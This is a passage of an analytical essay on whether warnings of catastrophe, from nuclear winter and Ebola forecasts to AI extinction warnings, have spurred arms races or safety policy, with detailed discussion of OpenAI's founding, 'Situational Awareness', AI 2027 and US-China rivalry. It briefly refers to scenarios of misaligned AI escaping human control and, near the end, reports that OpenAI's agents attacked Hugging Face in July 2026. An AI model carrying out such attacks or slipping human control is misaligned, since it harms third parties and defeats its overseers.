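The same fear of nuclear war also led to plans for new defences. In March 1983, before he had seen the film, Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles. He presented it as an escape from mutual destruction, but Soviet leaders saw it as a threat, because a country with a working shield could strike first without fear of retaliation. When Congress ordered the Department of Defense to report on what nuclear winter meant for American policy, the department discussed the initiative and civil defence as well as arms control. A warning about a shared catastrophe therefore does not determine the remedy, since a government can respond by giving up weapons or by trying to survive their use.

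Cooperation over a shared danger can also create suspicion. Soviet scientists who worked with Americans on nuclear winter were eager to use an American supercomputer. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, American intelligence officials feared that Soviet military specialists were posing as scholars to break codes and design weapons. In 1986 the Reagan administration sought new restrictions on Soviet access to supercomputers.

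Information about a rival has sometimes supported restraint. The satellites that helped disprove the missile gap later let each government check that the other was keeping to arms agreements. The evidence from Able Archer concerned the rival's fear rather than its strength, and an American who learned of it had reason to be more careful. The belief that a rival is ahead or about to be, especially when nobody can check it, seems to speed up building.

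### Ebola and the warning that looked false

Warnings are easier to test in epidemics than in arms races, because forecasters publish numbers and the outcome is known within months. In September 2014, as Ebola spread through West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases.

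Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, projected this figure for an epidemic without further intervention or changes in behaviour, such as safer burials. They also calculated that the epidemic would decline and eventually end if about 70 per cent of patients were in treatment units or in other places where they were unlikely to infect people. Each month of delay would roughly triple the number of new cases per day at the peak. They added that their higher projections would become "very unlikely" once governments carried out their promised measures.

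The forecast therefore paired a threat with a remedy, the kind of message that worked best in the health experiments. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the original projection for 27 December 2014 with the number of cases reported by then.

| Country | Projected without further action | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | About 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | About 7,600 | 9,409 |

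The headline forecast for Liberia was 28 times too high, but it assumed no further action, and people did a great deal. In *Questions and Answers* (2015), CDC pointed to new treatment units, home care kits and changes in behaviour. If the warning helped to prompt these responses, it was a self-defeating prophecy, which looked false because people acted on it.

Forecasters can excuse a failed prediction of disaster by claiming that they prevented it. We can check this claim by comparing the forecast with what happened before the remedy took effect. In mid-September 2014 the CDC model was less than 10 per cent too high for Liberia and less than 10 per cent too low for Sierra Leone. It was also too low for Sierra Leone in December, which we would not expect from a model that simply overestimated.

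But the largest figures depended on extending the trend for months. Between the end of September and 20 January, cases multiply about 48-fold if they double every 20 days, but only 22-fold if they double every 25 days. Meltzer and colleagues themselves suggested that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, and the January figure was nearly five months beyond their data. A rival model, in *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, allowed for people changing their behaviour as the epidemic went on. Another model, in *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola*, forecast no peak by the end of the year. The paper concluded that contact tracing and better infection control would not be enough to stop the disease, but Liberia's epidemic slowed dramatically.

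It is also hard to say how much the CDC forecast contributed to the response. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report that American officials recommended a rapid increase in aid because of the projections "and other factors". By March 2015, ten countries had provided about $2.2 billion. But the September report already mentioned recent commitments by the American government and international organisations, so its publication cannot have caused those. Officials may, however, have seen earlier estimates.

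A later analysis estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October. Those cases would have led to others, but 9,097 is still far fewer than the 218,000 "missing" cases in Liberia. Meltzer helped to write both that analysis and the forecast. Cases in Liberia began to fall before many of the American-built treatment units opened, and frightened families who stopped washing the bodies of their dead may deserve much of the credit. They are more likely to have learned from what they saw around them than from the forecast.

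### The Imperial College report

People had the same argument on a larger scale over Covid-19. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that the virus could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour on their own. They called that scenario unlikely. They estimated that milder measures, such as isolating the sick and shielding the elderly, might halve deaths but would still leave hospitals overwhelmed. A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home.

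The United Kingdom recorded fewer than 100,000 Covid deaths in 2020. Critics cited the gap between that figure and the projection as proof that the model was wrong, but the projection was for a course the country did not take. The American death toll eventually passed 1.1 million, close to the projection for milder measures, though this took about three years and vaccines arrived partway through.

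Sweden is a useful comparison because it closed much less by law than Britain did. At the rate projected for Britain without any response, Sweden would have had about 80,000 deaths. It recorded about 10,000 in 2020. Part of the difference came from Sweden's restrictions, but much of it probably came from people choosing to stay at home. So the projection for a public that did nothing was never a realistic forecast, as the original paper said, and we can't credit Britain's lockdown with the whole gap between its projected and actual deaths.

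We also can't credit the lockdown entirely to the report. Italy had locked down the whole country a week before the report appeared, and British ministers and the public had seen pictures of Italian hospitals. Ferguson's figures may have brought the decision forward by days, which could have saved many lives because cases were doubling every few days.

In both epidemics, the warning concerned a shared danger. Governments that acted did not give a rival an advantage, and they knew roughly what to do. Neither condition holds for AI if governments think caution means losing a race and experts disagree about the remedy.

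### Forecasts that keep voters at home

Elections are unusual because researchers can test by experiment whether a forecast changes what people do. In 2016, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 per cent chance of becoming president, but she lost. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) asked whether such forecasts might discourage people from voting.

They first showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race. Some read that their preferred candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote. Others read that she had an 87 per cent chance of winning, which is much the same projection in a different form. The first group expected her to get 56.5 per cent of the vote, and the second expected 64.6 per cent, a landslide. But about 93 per cent of people in each group said they would vote.

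Because saying so costs nothing, the researchers then ran a game in which voting cost money. Each of 1,171 players started with $15 and joined one of two teams for each of five rounds. A player could pay $1 to vote and improve the team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a forecast that the researchers had chosen at random. Voting fell by 3.4 per cent when the forecast odds of winning were 20 percentage points away from even, and by 6.9 per cent when they were 40 points away. The forecast share of the vote had no detectable effect.

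A forecast like this defeats itself only if the favourite's supporters stay at home more than the other side's. If 3.4% of the people who would have voted for the favourite stayed at home, and nobody else did, a lead of up to about 1.7 points would disappear. Clinton lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than 1 point each. But in the game, players on the stronger and weaker teams reacted in much the same way. If that happened in a real election, turnout would fall and the winner would usually stay the same. Westwood and colleagues argue that the effect might have been lopsided in 2016 because the people who followed the forecasts were mostly on the left.

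The statistician Andrew Gelman reviews objections to the study in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. The forecaster Nate Silver complained that the experiment had shown people to be underconfident. He was right about one of the measures, since people who read that the candidate had an 87 per cent chance of winning put it at about 70 per cent on average, although they overstated her margin. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, found no significant effect on intentions to vote among 854 people, and thought an effect on turnout was possible but unproven. Westwood's team replied that intentions were the wrong thing to measure. Gelman said he did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

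The game was not an election, and nobody in it had a civic duty to vote. Still, it is one of the few experiments in which a forecast changed how many people paid a real cost to influence the outcome. Players were less likely to pay to vote as the odds moved away from even, whether their team seemed likely to win or to lose. This suggests how a warning might produce fatalism, since a reader who believes that catastrophe is 99 per cent likely may have as little reason to act as one who believes it is 1 per cent likely.

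Forecasts can also affect elections by reassuring officials, who have far more influence than a single voter. Westwood and colleagues cite reports that the Obama administration's confidence in a Clinton victory contributed to its muted response to Russian interference. James Comey, the director of the FBI, later said that his certainty that she would win had influenced his decision to tell Congress, shortly before the vote, that he was reopening an investigation into her emails. If either decision cost Clinton the election, the forecasts of her victory helped cause her defeat, whatever their effect on turnout.

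## Whether warnings about AI have encouraged racing

The alarms over a German bomb and a missile gap were about a rival, while the warnings of nuclear winter were about the weapons themselves. Warnings about AI often combine the two. A company or government that speeds up after reading one may fear the technology, a rival getting it first, or both. We need to know which fear led it to speed up before we can blame a warning of catastrophe for a race.

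### Talk of a race when nobody is racing

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge assessed the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as those of an actual race, such as corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that some of the competition was real, since companies were fighting over a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

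Talk of an AI race can do harm even when there is no race. An official who believes that a rival is racing will see a safety rule as a handicap and joint research as help for the rival. Thilo Hagendorff argued in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) that an AI race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely.

Ó hÉigeartaigh restated the argument more sharply in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that American companies are racing one another, rather than China, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. If China's leaders come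 to believe that America is racing and start a crash programme in response, the false claim that China is racing will have become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as in Merton's example of two nations that expect war.

This argument is aimed at people who say that China must be beaten, not at everyone who says that AI might kill us. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself studies the risks of the most advanced AI. Anyone who blames catastrophe warnings for racing has to show that the warnings influenced particular decisions. The best evidence would be a document from the time in which the decision-maker cites the warning as a reason. A later recollection is weaker evidence, and the mere fact that the decision came after the warning is weaker still.

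### Founding a company to beat a less careful one

The founding of OpenAI is the best-documented case. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the danger. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

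Google bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in 2014. When OpenAI opened in December 2015, it announced that the world would need a leading laboratory able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". This is good evidence that fear of AI in the wrong hands contributed to the decision to found a competitor.

It is less clear how much of this was fear of misalignment. In early 2016 Musk told colleagues that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote that they shared his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an AGI dictatorship. They added that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI might let him do the same. These fears were about a person winning, so they were closer to the fear of a German bomb than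 to the fear of nuclear winter.

OpenAI's 2018 charter shows that the company's leaders saw the danger of a race. It promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that rival. But earlier that year Musk had written that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and in 2019 the company created a for-profit arm to raise the money it needed for computing power. In late 2022 it released ChatGPT, and Google's managers responded by declaring a "code red" and rushing out their own chatbot.

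OpenAI is the critics' strongest case. Warnings helped to create the company, and its product set off the commercial rush. But the case is weaker on what happened in between. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had ordinary business reasons to grow, and ChatGPT's success would have alarmed Google whatever the founders had read in 2015. Google's researchers had also invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and had built chatbots that the company was reluctant to release. Somebody would probably have released one before long.

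Altman has made the critics' argument himself. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was in a position to know about that decision, but he was recalling it more than seven years later. He was also teasing a critic, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

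The claim about DeepMind may not be about warnings. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference on superintelligence that Yudkowsky had helped to start. The introduction might have been just as useful if everyone at the conference had been optimistic about AI.

Anthropic repeated the pattern. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, researchers alarmed by the pace of progress at OpenAI left to found Anthropic after the release of GPT-3 in 2020. The company has justified building powerful models much as Altman did to Musk, saying that if such models are coming regardless, it would rather have careful developers at the frontier than leave it to others. In the assurance game, a developer behaves this way when it is certain that its rival will race. Many companies can reason this way about one another, and each one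 that does gives the next a stronger reason to join. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, and in July he announced a new AI company, xAI.

There is also evidence that fear of a race slowed Anthropic down for a time. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude the following March, after ChatGPT had already started the rush. So the warnings contributed to Anthropic's decision to enter the field and probably to its early restraint. Nobody has measured whether its entry or its restraint had the larger effect.

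### "Situational Awareness" and the Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, addressed the American government more directly in "Situational Awareness", a long essay published in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence might be only a few years away, that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize its importance, and that free countries might not survive if China built it first. To stay ahead, he wanted America to spend a trillion dollars expanding its computing power and energy supply.

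Aschenbrenner also took misalignment seriously, and he used it as an argument for speed. He argued that a country with a large lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make its AI safe, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A large lead also leaves room for caution in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. But Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on several things going right. China would have to refrain from attacking before America won, and then either accept American terms or collapse without intolerable harm. The American government would have to use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about misalignment. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator inside the United States.

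The essay reached investors. Transformer reports that Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly afterwards, which now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He therefore stands to gain from the build-out that he recommended. A sincere forecaster might make the same investments, so they are weak evidence about his motives, but his forecast has drawn some money into the build-out that would make it come true.

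Five months after the essay, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress create a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The main evidence that Aschenbrenner influenced this recommendation is that his essay came first. The Commission's job is to advise Congress about the risks of America's relationship with China, so its members had their own reasons to want America to win. One member, Jacob Helberg, advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces.

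The comparison with the Manhattan Project was also much older than the essay. Besides Altman's 2015 email to Musk, Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

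The better evidence of influence on government comes from the Biden administration. Transformer describes how the idea spread among officials that AGI could arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it might gain lasting dominance. Bostrom and others had developed this idea while studying existential risk. Citing WIRED's reporting, Transformer also names Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at the University of Oxford, among the people behind the October 2022 export controls, which restricted China's access to advanced chips. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

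This shows that people who worried about existential risk, and some of their ideas, had reached the White House, but not that fear of extinction produced the controls. The US government already regarded China as a military rival, which was reason enough to keep the best chips from the Chinese army. The controls also came a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer dates the administration's growing concern about AGI to after ChatGPT's release. Limiting China's access to chips is also different from speeding up AI development at home, though it may make China try harder to build its own chips.

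### One text, two warnings

Much of the confusion about whether warnings cause racing comes from texts that describe a danger from AI and a danger from China together. Some texts describe only one of them. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, focused on China in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, in which he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and the West does not. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes only the danger from AI.

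| Text | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's essay | China wins global dominance | Little or no safety regulation |
| US–China Commission's report | A rival acquires AGI first | A Manhattan Project for AGI |
| "Situational Awareness" | China wins, or superintelligence escapes control | Build fast, then spend some of the lead on safety |
| *AI 2027* | Misaligned AI, which leaders keep using for fear of China | None, but readers should prepare |
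| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superintelligence, whoever builds it | A worldwide halt |

The first two texts would encourage racing if people believed them, but they don't warn that AI itself will cause a catastrophe. The last text gives no country a reason to hurry, because if it is right, the winner dies with everyone else. The dispute is about the two texts in between.

Without China as a rival, "Situational Awareness" would lose most of its case for speed, and *AI 2027* would lose its explanation of why sensible people fail to stop. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a hostile reading that calls the *AI 2027* scenario "speculative science fiction", quotes its explanation that American leaders must continue, "in their eyes, or they will catastrophically lose to China". The words "in their eyes" show that this is the characters' belief, and the story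 goes on to describe the disaster it leads to. But a reader who already agrees with the characters may remember their reasoning and forget the disaster.

Vice President J. D. Vance is the most senior reader known to have responded in public. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, meaning Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI.

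Vance's answer is good evidence that the scenario reached someone with power, but very weak evidence that it made him want to race. He had said similar things before the scenario existed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his speech at the Paris AI summit that February, in which he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces. In the interview, he was willing to discuss the danger but not to promise that anyone would stop, which does show how a belief about China can cancel out a warning about AI.

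### What Chinese readers saw

Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* came close to separating the two warnings in practice. Less than a day after the scenario appeared, a Chinese technology outlet published a long article about it, which two large news platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, also carried. Its timeline included the automation of programming, Agent-4 surpassing human researchers and the final months of human control, but left out everything about China. A Tencent News blogger kept a line about China "waking up" to AI but dropped the fictional companies and the rivalry between the two countries. A 46-minute excerpt from a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, posted on the video site Bilibili, ended before the sections on misalignment and the race with China.

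Nobody outside China knows whether cautious writers, editors or officials made these cuts. The *AI 2027* website itself remained accessible in China, including its passages about coups and treacherous Chinese AIs, so the censors do not seem to have considered it very important.

Some readers did encounter the race. In a thread with about 155,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, many people objected that the scenario treated China as the villain. Some thought it was meant to influence American policy, and a few wanted their own government to take a harder line towards the United States. Jervis's spiral would begin with reactions like these, though the people posting were anonymous members of the public. One blogger covered the race with China in detail but described only the Race ending, without telling his readers that the scenario had another.

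This coverage is poor evidence that *AI 2027* encouraged China to race. Apart from the Zhihu thread, most of the posts with known view counts had between 24 and 844 views. The sanitised versions warned that AI might take over the world but omitted the claim that a rival was about to build it. That warning alone gives a country little reason to hurry. These versions also removed any reason to negotiate. Chinese officials can read the English original, but what they thought of it is unknown.

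Published reactions from Chinese experts mostly concern American policy. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that the race narrative encourages each government to see the other's precautions as offensive moves, and that this can become self-reinforcing. Transformer reports an example from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race to achieve global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark, relayed by one person, but it describes the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted, caused here by an official claim about a race rather than a warning of catastrophe.

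### Who benefits from talk of a race

American companies were citing the race with China to argue against regulation well before catastrophe scenarios became famous. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he told them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer traces the same argument through later campaigns.

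In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the ground that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. OpenAI's suggestions for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A lobbyist quoted in Lawfare supported a moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race with China.

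Abiri calls this argument the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He says it depends on three assumptions, all of which he doubts: that a lead will last, that rules greatly slow developers, and that arriving first makes a country safer. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If a lead lasts only months, it isn't worth dropping safety rules to get one. His evidence on the second is less convincing for AI, because much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, and testing a model for weeks before release must slow developers somewhat.

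The lobbying record is good evidence that companies found race framing useful, but weaker evidence that the framing changed the outcome. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but it never became law. Polls on race framing also suggest that voters are not demanding speed.

Companies have also used the same race to justify opposite policies. Anthropic's Amodei, who has since called for a slower pace, wanted tighter controls on chip exports so that democracies would stay ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls misguided and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". One side would win the race by restricting chip sales to China and the other by allowing them, so at least one company is probably using the race to support what it already wanted. Palantir and Scale AI, whose leaders urged the Pentagon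 to spend more on AI to counter China, won large military contracts in the same period.

The prospect of profit can explain most of the companies' behaviour without rivalry with China or fear of catastrophe. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and an investor can hope to profit from the next ChatGPT without worrying about extinction. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, but competition would have that effect in almost any industry.

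The change of administration in 2025 is a rough test of whether governments need to believe that superintelligence is imminent to talk of a race. Several of President Trump's advisers don't believe it is. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that AGI is close as a harmful distraction that events had more or less disproved, according to Transformer. The administration still talked of a race, but David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described winning as having the world run on American technology instead of China's. Since officials who dismiss imminent AGI can be just as keen to win, the warnings can't be the main reason for the talk of a race now, even if they helped to shape policy under Biden.

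Strategic rivalry is enough to explain much of the racing. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence officials responded by asking for more money. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews academic and policy writing and concludes that the framing largely comes from officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. The rivalry would have existed without warnings of catastrophe, though they may have raised its stakes.

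### Whether China's leaders were racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge would fail if China were already racing to superintelligence, because talk of a race would then be accurate, but the public evidence up to late 2026 mostly supports him. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, which aims to spread applications through industry. The national Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. The government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, as a state project to build AGI would require.

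Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but they have far less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock market flotation. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models are the way to reach AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add in The Wire China that most influential policy advisers in China were unconvinced that AGI was close, and that the government was taking steps on AI safety.

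Some evidence points the other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites both a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons and the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment. A government that guards its researchers this carefully considers AI strategically important, but it may not be racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cite an American news report from a year earlier that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. They still judge that China isn't obviously behaving as if it wanted to get there first, "at any rate in public".

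That qualification matters because a secret programme would be hard to tell from no programme until quite late. American officials who assumed the worst about Germany in 1942 had the same difficulty. But AGI would require enormous data centres and a great many advanced chips, which are harder to hide than a laboratory. The sources are also less independent of one another than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the 2025 restatement and co-wrote both the essay in The Wire China and the paper on which Transformer based its article. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work.

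It isn't clear that the American government was consistently racing either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened its export controls, for instance by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government would probably not let its rival buy these chips if it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world.

Beliefs about AGI could still cause trouble even if neither government is racing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. A leader who thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage might attack to prevent it, even if the advantage is imaginary. Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous one, and that a faster, more open race might shorten it. This would require the racers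 to be open with each other, which framing AI development as a race tends to discourage.

### Whether silence would have helped

Defenders of warnings reply that development would have gone ahead even if everyone had kept quiet. This is probably right about governments. China published its plan for world leadership in AI without prompting from Kokotajlo or Aschenbrenner, and American companies were already using the China argument by 2018. If the people who worry about catastrophe had said nothing, officials would have heard about AI mainly from the people selling it.

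The reply is weaker when people use it to justify racing. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing usually claim that China would race whatever the United States did, and that diplomacy is therefore pointless. Nobody has tested how China would respond to American restraint. The two governments have since agreed to hold talks on AI, which may produce some evidence. Until then, an official who treats the claim as fact is assuming the answer to the most important question in the assurance game.

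For companies, silence might have made a difference. Without the warnings of the early 2010s, Altman and Musk might not have founded OpenAI, and the rush that followed ChatGPT might have started later. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there was a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI would not have existed without the warnings, and that OpenAI brought the rush forward by two years. On average, the warnings would then have brought it forward by one year. We would have to weigh that lost year against whatever the warnings achieved in the same period, including the safety research that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have done and the fact that some of their founders were worried at all. Losing a year is serious if safety researchers would have used it well, but without the warnings there would have been far fewer of them.

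## Whether warnings about AI have prompted or discouraged policy

Without warnings of an AI catastrophe, companies might have raced less, but governments might also have done less to make AI safe. Warnings have come in waves since 2023, so we can compare what governments did after each one. But every wave coincided with a striking new product or an accident, and officials may have been reacting to that instead.

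### The extinction statement and Bletchley

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter calling for a six-month pause. No leading laboratory paused. On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

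The sentence asked for no particular measure, which may be why politicians found it easy to repeat. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address that September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in October, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in warning that advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models.

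In March 2023 Sunak's government published a "pro-innovation" policy paper with little in it about catastrophe, but its tone changed within months. The extinction statement appeared between then and the summit, but in the same period ChatGPT spread and Sunak met the heads of the laboratories. His speech shows that the statement helped him justify the summit, but not that the summit depended on it. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said Britain would not rush to regulate. His government passed no law on the most advanced models.

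In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. His aide Bruce Reed said that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a murderous AI at Camp David, and that it gave him plenty more to worry about. But seven companies had already made safety commitments to the White House in July, so the film almost certainly did not start the policy. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act has lasted longer, but the EU had proposed it in 2021, before either warning.

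### A veto and a milder law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and let the state sue AI developers who failed to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, he feared that the bill would burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation. He also argued that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive.

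Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, had objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored proven ones, such as misinformation and discrimination. Talk of catastrophe gave opponents an argument they could not have used against a bill on deepfakes. Newsom signed several deepfake bills in the same month. But companies would have complained about the cost of SB 1047 no matter how its supporters described the danger.

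A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended much of what the new law contains. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. No AI disaster on that scale had happened in the meantime. So warnings can lead to legislation without an accident, but in this case only after legislators dropped the provisions companies disliked most.

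### The reaction against "doomers"

By February 2025, national governments had turned away from AI safety. France named the summit it hosted in Paris that month the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, though Britain objected that it didn't address national security enough. The same week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

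Warnings of catastrophe probably did not cause this turn. The United States had a new president, the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that rivalled American ones, and European leaders were worried about falling behind. But the warnings gave supporters of a faster pace "doomers" to argue against.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote in August 2025 that the doomers had been wrong to expect one model to improve itself and leave its rivals behind. In October he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening legislators into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in January 2026 that talk of the end of the world was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

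Total investment offers little support for Huang's complaint. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites figures showing that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. It might have risen faster without those warnings, and nobody seems to have measured the investment in safety that Huang had in mind. AI shares did fall for a few days during the alarm of September 2026, according to *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). But when Anthropic filed for a stock market flotation, it told investors itself that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

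Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation. Amodei replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, also reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But many of the state laws that companies found burdensome had nothing to do with extinction. Colorado's 2024 law, for instance, concerned discrimination by algorithms in decisions such as hiring.

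### Why one resignation had such an effect

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and employees of AI companies issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that public attention was mostly on cybersecurity in August and shifted to the loss of human control in September.

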